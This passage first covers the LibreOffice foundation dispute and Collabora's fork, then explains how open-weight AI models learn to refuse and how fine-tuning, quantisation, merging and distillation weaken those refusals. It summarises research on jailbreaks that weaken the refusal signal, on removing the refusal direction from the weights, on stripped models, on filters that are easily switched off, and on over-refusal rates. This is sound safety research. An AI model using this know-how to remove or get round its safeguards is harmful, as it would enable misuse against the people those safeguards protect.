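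TDF says these arrangements endangered its charitable status. Vignoli, who speaks for TDF, wrote in a blog post on 5 April 2026 that its lawyers had found the decisions incorrect under non-profit law. According to the post, a first audit in 2023 raised concerns and a second in 2024 confirmed them. One email that became public gave the amount of misused funds as €20,599.62. Losing charitable status could have meant back taxes and penalties, and perhaps the end of the foundation.

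The former directors reply that they acted in good faith. Behrens said TDF wanted LibreOffice in the app stores and needed the companies to do the work, and that the board stopped the arrangement in 2022 as soon as it learned of possible legal problems. Meeks has said directors took no part in decisions on contracts their employers were competing for. By his count in 2023, Collabora had won about 7 of the 24 contracts it bid for.

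In 2024 TDF's board refused to seat Nouws on the membership committee, although he had won enough votes. By January 2025 the committee had declined to renew the membership of three active contributors, including Nouws. Phipps, by then the board's deputy chair, objected that the statutes gave the committee no such power and that an expulsion required a hearing. Another director, Paolo Vecchi, replied that the committee had full authority over membership.

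The statutes had left the details of admission and exclusion to a bylaw. In late 2025 Gautier, a founder of TDF who works for it and sits on its board, told French-speaking members that nobody had written that bylaw. She published a draft. The final version obliges members to resign if their employer is involved in a legal claim for endangering the foundation, and otherwise lets the committee remove them for at least three years. The board adopted it in January 2026 by five votes to one. It did not count Phipps's vote, on the grounds that he had attached a condition.

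At the start of April 2026, the membership committee used the new rule to remove about 30 people connected with Collabora. Collabora called this guilt by association in *TDF ejects its core developers* and said none of its people had been on the board for more than two years. Vignoli said the members had received two warnings and called the measure "a necessary evil". In his view, a foundation is really a subsidiary if people from its largest commercial contributor even partly govern it.

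That last argument is weak. Based on the 2025 figure, thirty people were about a fifth of the trustees. If they had all voted together under proportional representation, they would have been guaranteed only one of the seven board seats, and the statutes would have limited them to two. Brockmeier also points out that many open-source foundations have representatives of their largest contributors on their boards.

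TDF's legal argument is harder to judge because TDF has not published the audits. Vignoli said the removals helped TDF pass a third audit. Collabora says this audit ended in 2025 and did not mention expulsions. If so, the removals came too late to affect it. Both sides agree that the old trademark arrangement had to end, and it ended in 2022. Removing dozens of people who never sat on the board seems out of proportion to the problem, unless the unpublished audits contain something worse.

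The procedure is also in doubt. Under the 2012 statutes, changes to the membership bylaw need the trustees' approval as well as the board's, but Brockmeier describes only a board vote. The directors could perhaps argue that they were adopting a first bylaw rather than changing one. When Brockmeier asked whether a lawyer qualified in Germany had checked the text, Vignoli answered only that lawyers had reviewed it.

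Elections have also fallen behind schedule. The board's term ended in February 2026, but by late April the membership committee had still not called the election that should have begun the previous October. The board kept its powers because the statutes keep directors in office until their successors take over, but it changed who could vote while its own election was overdue. Meeks calls it a "rump" board and complains that it has only one programmer left.

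Collabora wrote that it seemed to be "back where we were fifteen years ago". As in 2010, the people in charge excluded contributors over a conflict of interest. But Oracle owned the copyright in the code, and TDF does not. Collabora's developers lost their votes but kept every right to the software, including their copyright in what they had written.

Collabora used those rights when it moved its branch of the code to its own server and announced a simpler suite with no Java and no database program. In July 2026 it released Collabora Office 26.04, an open-source desktop suite based on LibreOffice. Hall (2026) reviewed the release in *Collabora Office 26.04 Takes On Open Source's Office Disrupter Wannabes* and found it stable and slightly faster than LibreOffice. Collabora said it would still contribute to LibreOffice where that made sense, but would no longer invest heavily in it.

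Collabora appears to have cut back already. Its employees wrote 43% of LibreOffice's patches in the year to April 2026, Brockmeier reported. By Vignoli's count, all seven contributing companies together made only 37% of the commits in the year to September, and half of that period came before the removals. TDF has hired more programmers to make up for the loss. It still relies on Collabora for some security work because Caolán McNamara, who wrote most of the November fixes, works there. He helped found TDF but is no longer a member.

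## What safety training leaves in the weights, and what a download does not include

When Collabora's programmers lost their votes at TDF, they could carry on alone because they had the suite's full source code. Most people who change an open-weight model have less to work with. They get the weights that safety training produced, but usually not the examples and tests the model's developers used, and none of the safeguards that run on their servers.

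### How a model learns to refuse

Reflection, an American company, described its safety training step by step when it released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the engineers first filtered sexual content and sensitive personal data out of the text from which Beam learned language. They plan to add filters for individual kinds of harm.

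Next, the engineers had other models write examples of good answers. One model received Reflection's safety policy and a request, and wrote several answers with the reasoning behind each. A judge model discarded any answer that helped with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Another model then rewrote the reasoning in the remaining answers to read as general thinking about safety rather than a recital of the policy. The engineers removed the policy before training on the examples, so a model trained this way has to apply the policy without seeing its text.

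They repeated the process in rounds. After each one, they searched for requests that made the model do something harmful or refuse something innocent, and added these to the next set of examples. In the final version, only 1.6% of the examples at this stage were for safety.

In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model responded to further requests and a judge model graded its responses. If the request was harmful, the model passed by refusing or by steering the conversation towards something safe. If it was harmless, the model passed by answering. The engineers used five harmful requests for every harmless one.

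Reflection applied all this training to a separate "safety teacher". It trained a second teacher for skills such as programming, then trained Beam to imitate both. Reinforcement learning raised the safety teacher's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms but cut its answers to harmless ones by 10.5%. The final stage partly reversed this, lowering the refusals by 4.4% and raising the harmless answers by 9.9%. So further training had already removed some refusals before anyone outside the company had a copy of Beam.

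### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, comes from a 2023 paper by Rafailov and colleagues. It adjusts the weights to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β·log( πθ(y₊|x) / πref(y₊|x) ) − β·log( πθ(y₋|x) / πref(y₋|x) ) ) ]

- x is the request, y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the rejected one.
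- θ stands for the weights of the model in training, and πθ(y|x) is the probability that this model gives answer y to request x.
- πref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, an unchanging copy of the model from before this stage.
- β is a positive number that the developers choose, often about 0.1. A higher β keeps the model closer to the reference.
- log is the natural logarithm, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1.
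- E is the average over all the preference pairs, and the minus sign makes a better result a lower loss.

DPO trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely, and the rejected answer less likely, than they were in the reference model. We can work through the request for a fake review of a rival's bakery, with β set to 1 for simplicity. The two models start out identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the refusal and halves the probability of the fake review, the number inside σ becomes log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39. σ(1.39) is about 0.8, so the loss falls to about 0.22.

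The formula does not include the reason the refusal was better. Whether the model also refuses to write a fake letter from a doctor depends on how it generalises from many such pairs. The loss can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected answer falls by a larger factor.

The finished model works without the pairs or the reference model, so a developer can publish the weights and keep the rest private.

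### How refusal appears inside the model

As a model reads a request, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers. Arditi and colleagues compared these numbers across requests in 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), and found that refusal depended largely on one "direction", a particular pattern of change across the numbers. Suppressing this pattern made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones too.

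Safety training seems to leave something fairly simple in the weights. A model may recognise fraud and weapons in different ways, but its refusals of both seem to depend on the same small mechanism. This helps explain why people can remove refusals without damaging much else in the model.

Zhao and colleagues later found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from their own refusal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same separation in five families of models. In one of Meta's Llama models, the two representations were closely linked in the middle layers but separate in the later ones, so a request could activate one without the other.

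Jailbreaks seem to exploit this gap. Chua and colleagues found that asking a model to play a character weakened the refusal pattern but left the harmfulness pattern in place. Rewording the request did the opposite, and disguising it as computer code weakened both. The harmfulness pattern then reappeared as the model wrote its answer, generally too late to stop the answer. A stripped model may therefore still detect that a request is harmful while answering it in full, and anyone who wanted to restore its refusals could build on that detection.

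*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) had already reported a related weakness. Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with versions that lacked this training and found that safety training had mainly changed the first few words of their answers. Even a model without safety training tended to continue with a refusal if its answer already began with words such as "I cannot". A safety-trained model often continued a harmful answer once someone had supplied its opening.

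Developers have since tried to train models to stop later in an answer or conversation. Reflection's examples include conversations that already contain harmful material, where the model has to recover and refuse. The models behind the 2024 findings also answered immediately, whereas many current models write out their reasoning first, so the opening words of their answers may matter less.

*HARC* also proposes extra training that links the harmfulness and refusal patterns, so that one sets off the other. This training cut the average success rate of jailbreaks by more than three quarters in both main test models. But the experiments assumed an attacker who could only write prompts, so they don't show whether the link would hold against someone who changes the weights.

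### Safeguards outside the weights

Refusals are only part of what protects a commercial AI service. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), distinguishes safeguards in the model from safeguards in the system around it. Users can sometimes see the difference. In *UniSAFE* (2026), a test of models that handle both images and text, some commercial systems blocked a request with an error message and in other cases the model itself apologized and declined, but the open models did neither.

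Someone who downloads only the weights does not get:

- **Filters.** These are separate programs that check requests and answers and block harmful ones.
- **Monitoring.** A company can look for misuse on its own service, but it cannot see what people do with a downloaded model.
- **Account controls.** The company can check who its customers are and ban those who break its rules. A downloaded model needs no account.
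- **Later patches.** Corrections to the company's hosted version do not reach a downloaded copy.
- **Safety data, reward models and tests.** Reward models are the models that score answers during training. Most developers keep these, along with their examples and many of their tests, to themselves.

Some developers publish a filter alongside the weights. Mistral, a French AI company, released one called Shieldstral in 2026. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that anyone who runs the model can easily switch such a filter off. Filters therefore mainly help people who want a safe product.

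Casper and colleagues also illustrate why patches matter with OpenAI's April 2025 update to its closed model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

Software companies cannot recall old copies either, and Apache's security fixes protected only the OpenOffice users who installed them. Software forks and model forks differ more in what they can repair themselves. LibreOffice's founders copied the macro settings as readable code, so Caolán McNamara could later trace and correct the flaws in them. A model's weights contain no passage about fraud that a programmer could read and correct in the same way. The refusal direction is the nearest thing researchers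 have found, and it affects refusals of all kinds.

Fixes are also harder to pass on. LibreOffice's developers could copy a few corrected lines from Apache OpenOffice and leave the rest of their program alone. A model developer usually delivers an improvement as a complete new set of weights. Anyone who has fine-tuned the old set must repeat the fine-tuning on the new one or do without the improvement.

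### Models that come with their data

A few developers publish something closer to source code. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, releases its OLMo models with their training data, code and intermediate versions. In 2025, the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the country's national supercomputing centre published their Apertus models with the training data and methods.

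Ai2's Tulu 3, from 2024, is especially relevant to forks because it is a derivative. Ai2 took the base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which had not been through Meta's safety training, and trained them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. About 110,000 of the roughly 940,000 examples in the first stage of training concerned safety. Ai2 did not need Meta's private safety data, and it published its own examples, preference pairs, code and tests, which others can now use to train their own models.

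The K2 Team at a university in Abu Dhabi released a larger collection with *K2-Horizon* (2026). It covers six models, ranging from 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights, and includes 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 intermediate versions and the records of 58 training runs. The team published the programs that generate the data for the later stages of training. A fork's developers can use these to produce similar data, though probably not an exact copy.

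With such a release, unlike with weights alone, a fork's developers can search the data to see what the model learned about a dangerous subject, and test versions from before and after each training stage to find out when it began to refuse. They can also change the safety examples, for instance to reduce over-refusal of medical questions, and repeat the later training.

Few outsiders could afford to repeat the initial training of the largest K2-Horizon model, which processed 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Safety training needs far less data, so a small group could realistically redo it on a small model, and would have the original model's tests to check the result.

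A fully published model can still be unsafe. The K2 Team gave its largest model separate training in five areas, including search and tool use, none of which was safety. The model refuses most openly harmful questions in conversation but often fails to refuse when it works as an agent, using tools to act on a computer. It fully refused only 23.1% of direct requests to run malicious code. The team found much the same weaknesses in all six model sizes and concluded that the training recipe caused them. Since the recipe is public, other developers can try to correct it.

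### How much the original model refused

Original models differ widely in how much they refuse, and a derivative can lose only the refusals its original had. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, became the best-known permissive example. The non-profit SaferAI tested it on offensive hacking and on biology that could serve both medicine and weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test.

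It would be wrong to conclude that GLM-5.2 never refuses. Its refusal rate varies enormously with the test:

| Tester | Requests | GLM-5.2's refusals |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks | None |
| CAISI | 30 openly malicious questions about hacking | Most |
| CAISI | 10 tasks of building a working attack on software | None |
| *K2-Horizon* | Direct malicious tasks for agents | 71.6% refused in full |
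| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Ordinary chat prompts | 2.2% |

The wording of the requests probably explains much of this. Each of CAISI's 30 questions stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them even when the testers used a known jailbreak. The software tasks required similar skills but stated no such purpose, and the model worked on them without objecting. Security professionals do this kind of work legitimately, so a refusal would not always be right. In its pilot, Tech Against Terrorism similarly found that models complied more often when the testers gave research as their motive.

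CAISI tested the closed American models with their makers' filters switched on, and GLM-5.2 with no additional safeguards, as people would run it on their own computers. This is a fair comparison of what users can get from each model. But it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the weights, because a filter may have stopped requests that the closed model itself would have answered.

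Anthropic's comparison has the same limitation. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. None of these attacks succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this result, but CAISI's earlier findings are consistent with it.

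Some open-weight models are more cautious. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b declined 4.3% of ordinary chat prompts in Reflection's tests, about twice GLM-5.2's rate. This is evidence of over-refusal, but not much evidence of how the two compare on harmful requests. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests but answered only 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection found no open-weight model that did better on both measures. However, Reflection designed the test and trained Beam with a similar grading system, which may have raised Beam's score.

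A high refusal rate does not guarantee safe answers either. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language test, compared four models' answers to more than 9,000 questions. Kimi-K2.5 refused around 30% of them and DeepSeek-V3.2 less than 12%, yet 28% of Kimi's answers were unsafe, compared with 24% of DeepSeek's. When Kimi answered, it was evidently more likely than DeepSeek to give harmful details. Qwen3.5-397B refused about half the questions and gave unsafe answers to 11%.

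These differences affect how to judge a derivative. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's software tasks, so nobody could calculate what share of its refusals a fine-tune kept on them. A derivative of Beam starts with far more refusals to lose, though some of them may have been mistakes.

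## How ordinary modification weakens refusals by accident

LibreOffice's developers could rewrite the tool that creates letters without affecting the macro warnings, because the two are separate code. A model's weights aren't divided this way. The model uses many of the same weights to refuse to write a fake review as it does to write a real one. Someone who changes the weights for an unrelated purpose can therefore change the refusals too, and may never notice.

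### Why nothing protects the refusals

For most derivatives, the new weights are the original's plus a change:

θ′ = θ + Δθ

Here θ stands for the original model's weights and Δθ for the amount added to each one. In a fine-tune, training produces Δθ. In a quantised copy, Δθ is the rounding error, and in a merge it is a fraction of the difference between the two parent models' weights.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal of fine-tuning as finding the Δθ that makes this sum as small as possible:

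Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

- uᵢ is the user's request in training example i, sᵢ is the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), and aᵢ is the answer the model should learn to give.
- p is the probability that the changed model gives that answer.
- Σ adds up the results for all the examples. The minus sign means that more probable answers make the sum smaller.

Suppose a bakery fine-tunes a model on 1,000 customer questions about allergens and opening hours. The training objective is a sum of 1,000 terms, none of which involves a request for a fake review of a rival. Two weight changes Δθ that make the 1,000 answers equally likely get the same score, even if one keeps the model's refusal to write the fake review and the other destroys it. Fine-tuning can therefore remove the refusal by accident, because the sum doesn't penalize losing it.

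This only shows that a loss is possible. How often it happens, and how large it is, are matters for experiment.

### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

Qi and colleagues were the first to show that harmless examples can weaken refusals. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. The training data were three widely used datasets: Alpaca and Dolly, which contain general requests and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which has questions about images. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 being the most harmful, and the table gives the share that got a 5.

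| Training data | Llama-2, before and after | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3%, 16.1% | 5.5%, 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6%, 12.1% | 4.5%, 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 0%, 18.8% | Not tested |

If every answer below the top grade for harmfulness counts as a refusal, Llama-2 kept 84% of its refusals after training on Alpaca and GPT-3.5 kept 72%. This method can overstate how many refusals survived, since an answer graded 4 could still be harmful. The models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests, perhaps because the original safety training had covered those topics less well.

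Qi and colleagues used Meta's recommended settings for Llama-2. When they used fewer examples per update and raised the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, the model generally became more harmful. Extra passes through the data did not necessarily make it more harmful.

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tested six small models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. They trained each on the Dolly dataset with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The training ran on one modest graphics chip on Google's Colab service. They then gave the models 2,400 prompts, many of them designed to provoke abuse, and used a classifier to count the replies that attacked people for characteristics such as race or religion.

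| Model | Before its maker's chat training | As released | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | Not public | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Not public | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Five of the six models became clearly more toxic, and Llama-2 barely changed. Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possible causes. If models forget their safety training, each should return to the toxicity rate it had before that training. If they learn a new style from the data, they should all end up at a similar rate. The results are inconclusive because the models' rates were close together both before chat training and after training on Dolly. But Gemma-2B ended well above its rate before chat training, which forgetting alone would not explain.

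The same study also tested 12 popular derivatives that other people had published on Hugging Face. Two were stripped models. Of the other ten, six were more toxic than the original and four were less toxic. Toxicity fell by at most 0.3 percentage points in those four, but rose from 3.5% to 10.0% in one Phi-3 derivative and from 1.1% to 6.7% in one Gemma derivative. The direction of the change is hard to predict. On the most provocative prompts, a version of Llama-3.1 for German speakers was less toxic than the original, while a version for Chinese speakers was more toxic. None of the 12 makers had published any safety results.

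Toxicity is a poor measure of refusals, however, because a model can help with fraud in polite language. One of the stripped models, a version of Gemma-2-2B, scored 0.8% for toxicity, compared with 0.6% for the original, so the test barely detected the modification.

### Which settings and data cost most

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured refusals more directly and found much larger losses. They fine-tuned two models on 100 or 5,000 examples from Alpaca, either changing all the weights or using LoRA, and had a model from OpenAI judge the answers to harmful requests. These are the compliance rates:

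| Model and method | Original | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

A hundred examples is very little training. Guo and colleagues trained on them five times in batches of 20, so they updated the weights only 25 times.

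The results for all weights need some caution, because the training damaged the Llama model in other ways. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, close to the 25% or so expected from guessing. Few people would publish such a model. But after 100 examples, Qwen's compliance rate had risen from 7% to 64% while its MMLU score had fallen by less than five points, so a developer who checked only its knowledge might well have published it.

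LoRA did much less damage to both models' knowledge, and after 100 examples it had not weakened their refusals. After 5,000 examples, Llama complied with 45% of harmful requests, though its knowledge score was only three points below the original's. The LoRA results are probably closer to what happens in practice, since people with limited hardware usually choose LoRA. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on school mathematics problems also made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B substantially less safe, though training on harmful examples reduced safety more. LoRA therefore delays the loss in some cases but does not reliably prevent it.

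Guo and colleagues also looked for the cause. In the fine-tuned Llama, the internal signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer as before, but the signal for complying now grew faster and overtook it. Copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the original preference for refusing, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final layer determines the next word almost directly. A simpler test is more convincing. They took a Llama model that had received extra safety training and then lost much of it. When they started its answers with an apology, its compliance rate dropped from 59.6% to 2.1%. The model could evidently still refuse but had stopped beginning its answers that way, which fits the earlier finding that safety training mainly affects the first few words.

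*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations. One is the idea that a safe model occupies a "safe basin", a region of possible weights within which it remains safe, and that training for a new task can push it out. This is compatible with Guo's account, which describes what the model does after its weights have moved.

The choice of training data also affects how much safety a model loses. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama-3.2-1B on the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, once with the datasets' answers and once with answers the model had written itself. Training on the model's own answers reduced safety far less, and with Dolly it made the model slightly safer after the first pass through the data. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't explain the loss, and the main cause seems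 to be the unfamiliar content or style of the datasets' answers. This result is uncertain because the paper describes its models as instruction-tuned but links to the base versions, which would have had little safety training to lose.

The original developer's choice of safety examples also affects how much safety survives fine-tuning. For *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, researchers trained copies of a Llama-2 base model on safety examples that were either similar or dissimilar to the data for a later task. The copies with dissimilar examples stayed safer after fine-tuning on that task, by as much as 10.33% on the harmfulness score. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives mathematical limits on how far fine-tuning can improve a skill while preserving safety. These limits also depend on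 how similar the safety data is to the fine-tuning data. Someone who has the weights but not the safety examples cannot measure that similarity.

The learning rate is easier to control. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmfulness rose with the learning rate and then levelled off, so a lower rate may be a simple precaution. This result agrees with Qi and colleagues' findings from two years earlier.

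### Quantisation

Rounding the weights involves no new examples. Suppose one weight is 0.137 and the quantised copy can store only multiples of 0.05. The weight becomes 0.15, the nearest multiple, so Δθ for that weight is 0.013. With 4 bits there are 16 possible values, which cover a range of 0.75 at this spacing. With 8 bits there are 256 values, about 0.003 apart over the same range, so 0.137 becomes roughly 0.138 and the error is about a tenth as large.

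Each rounding error is small, but a model has billions of them. Whether they add up to a change in refusals depends on the number of bits, the rounding method and the model.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. The first six formats below belong to GGUF, a family of file formats popular for running models on home computers. AWQ and GPTQ are methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights.

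| Format | Approximate bits per weight | Largest change in refusal rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 51.4 |

The GGUF results changed little down to 4 bits and more below that, as one would expect. AWQ and GPTQ did not follow this pattern. In seven of the 11 copies made with these two methods, refusals fell by at least 12 points on Kadadekar's main measure, while text quality stayed about the same or improved. A redistributor who checked only text quality would have missed the drop. It may have happened because the sample text contained few refusals, so that, as with fine-tuning, nothing in the process preserved the model's tendency to refuse.

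*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) found much smaller effects with the same two methods. The share of safe answers from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 83.3% to 80.6% with AWQ and to 78.7% with GPTQ, while Gemma-7B became very slightly safer with both. Model size may explain part of the difference, since Kadadekar's largest losses included those of a Llama model with only 1 billion weights, but Kadadekar also found losses of 12 and 16 points in a Mistral model of about 7 billion weights.

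Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, had five linguists rate answers to 1,067 sensitive questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 7.4% of them at full precision and 7.8% when quantized to 4 bits with QUIK. When quantized to 2 bits with QUIP#, it gave unsafe answers to 13.5%, and another 6.3% of its answers were gibberish or repeated text. A stripped version of the same model gave unsafe answers to 37% at full precision.

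No quantization method was the safest for every model. On the same questions, this time with a model as judge, QUIK was the safest of three 4-bit methods for Llama and the least safe for Mistral-7B. A 2-bit copy of Llama made with a fourth method, AQLM, was safer than a 4-bit copy made with QUIP#, so the number of bits is only a rough guide to safety.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, offers an explanation for these disagreements. Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, and 4-bit rounding moved two of them in opposite directions:

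- Llama-3.2-3B became stricter. It complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm.
- Qwen2.5-3B became easier to push. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, it went on to give harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%.
- Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

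Kaya then made copies with artificial errors of the same size as the real ones but in a random pattern. On average, these hardly changed refusals. When Kaya reversed the sign of every real error, both effects appeared to reverse, and doubling the errors made both larger. The outcome therefore depends on the exact pattern of the errors, not just their size. Every method of rounding produces a different pattern, so two people can both publish a "4-bit copy" of the same model and get different refusals.

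None of Kaya's 8-bit copies changed significantly after correction for the number of tests. Neither did the Q4_K_M copies of the two affected models, which agrees with Kadadekar's results for that format. But Kaya found no measurement that predicts which copies will change. A version of Llama with only half the usual rounding error was already 5.8 points less compliant, and the standard check of a copy's quality would probably have missed the change.

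### Merging

A simple merge averages the parents' weights, and that can dilute safety training. Suppose a weight was 0.30 in a base model and safety training moved it to 0.50. If someone merges the safety-trained model with another copy that never had this training, in equal parts, the weight becomes 0.40. Half of the change is gone. In general, if θ₀ is the base model's weights, s is the change from safety training and α is the safe parent's share, then

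α·(θ₀ + s) + (1 − α)·θ₀ = θ₀ + α·s

If both parents have the same safety training, the weight is 0.50 in each and stays at 0.50 in the merged model. That may be why merges of two safe models usually seem to remain safe. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that the ten pairwise merges of five fine-tuned models complied with almost none of the plainly harmful requests they were given. Those requests were short and direct, though, which made them relatively easy to refuse. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cautions that a merged model may behave unsafely in ways that neither parent did, and that nobody can test every possible request.

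Merging a model with a less safe one shifts its behaviour towards that of the less safe model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged chat versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their own base models in different proportions. As the base model's share increased, scores on a test of toxic text fell and then settled near the base model's level. Merging did not increase knowledge of dangerous subjects.

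The paper seems too optimistic in arguing that such a merge must be at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can download anyway. A base model often continues a request instead of answering it, but a merge may have inherited enough chat training to answer it clearly and usefully. Averaging also does not guarantee that behaviour changes smoothly, so keeping half of the weight change could preserve nearly all the refusals or hardly any.

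Merging in a model whose refusals were deliberately removed should have a similar effect. If its maker removed them by changing the weights, an equal merge with the unmodified original keeps half of that change. The person doing the merge may not know that the refusals were removed.

### Distillation

A student model learns from its teacher's answers, so it can learn only the behaviour that those answers show. The objective is the same sum as for fine-tuning, with the teacher's answers as aᵢ. Suppose a teacher would refuse to write a fake review, but the developer asks it only for 10,000 solutions to mathematics problems. The student then trains on helpful answers and no refusals. A student that started as a base model gets no training in refusing, while one that started as a safety-trained model can lose refusals, as it could in any other fine-tuning.

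Some of the fine-tuning experiments were small distillations, in which one model is trained to imitate another. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on Alpaca, a dataset of answers generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. According to Fraser and colleagues, the version of Alpaca that Qi's team used left out questions related to safety. Llama-2 became more harmful even though text-davinci-003 was a commercial model from a company that trains its models to refuse harmful requests.

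Distilled reasoning models may be at greater risk. Developers often make them by training a small model on a larger model's long worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming. The training data contains thousands of examples in which the reasoning leads to an answer, and perhaps none in which it leads to a refusal. Li and others, cited by Fraser and colleagues, found that training on long step-by-step reasoning can increase safety risks even more than ordinary fine-tuning.

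A developer can limit the loss by including refusals among the teacher's answers. Reflection did this with Beam's safety teacher, and most of that teacher's refusals survived.

### Which process costs most

The share of refusals kept, the measure introduced at the beginning, allows a rough comparison of some of these results. In the ranges below, an answer counts as a refusal unless the graders marked it harmful, though a few figures use the share of safe answers instead. The ranges cover only models as their makers released them.

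| Change | Share of refusals kept |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights on harmless data | 26% to 88% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA on harmless data | 59% to 104% |
| Quantising to 2 bits | 83% to 96% |
| Quantising to 4 bits | Usually 90% to 119%, but at most 43% in Kadadekar's worst case |
| Quantising to 8 bits | About 100% |

Distillation into a base model probably weakens refusals the most if the training answers contain no refusals, since the base model starts with almost none. Merging two models that both refuse reliably weakens refusals relatively little, but merging in an unsafe model could weaken them almost as much as distillation does.

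Losses of refusals compound from one generation to the next. If a fine-tune keeps 84% of the original model's refusals and a quantised copy of the fine-tune keeps 95% of those, the copy has about 80% of the original's. Losses can compound further in families like IBM's Granite 3.1, which has five generations of derivatives.

The studies disagree most about fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2 kept 84% of its refusals after training on Alpaca, while Guo and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 kept 26% after training on just 100 Alpaca examples. Guo's team used a higher learning rate and much smaller batches, both of which Qi's team had already linked to larger drops in refusals. The two studies also used different models and judges. The 26% figure is therefore more useful as a warning about careless training than as an estimate for a typical fine-tune.

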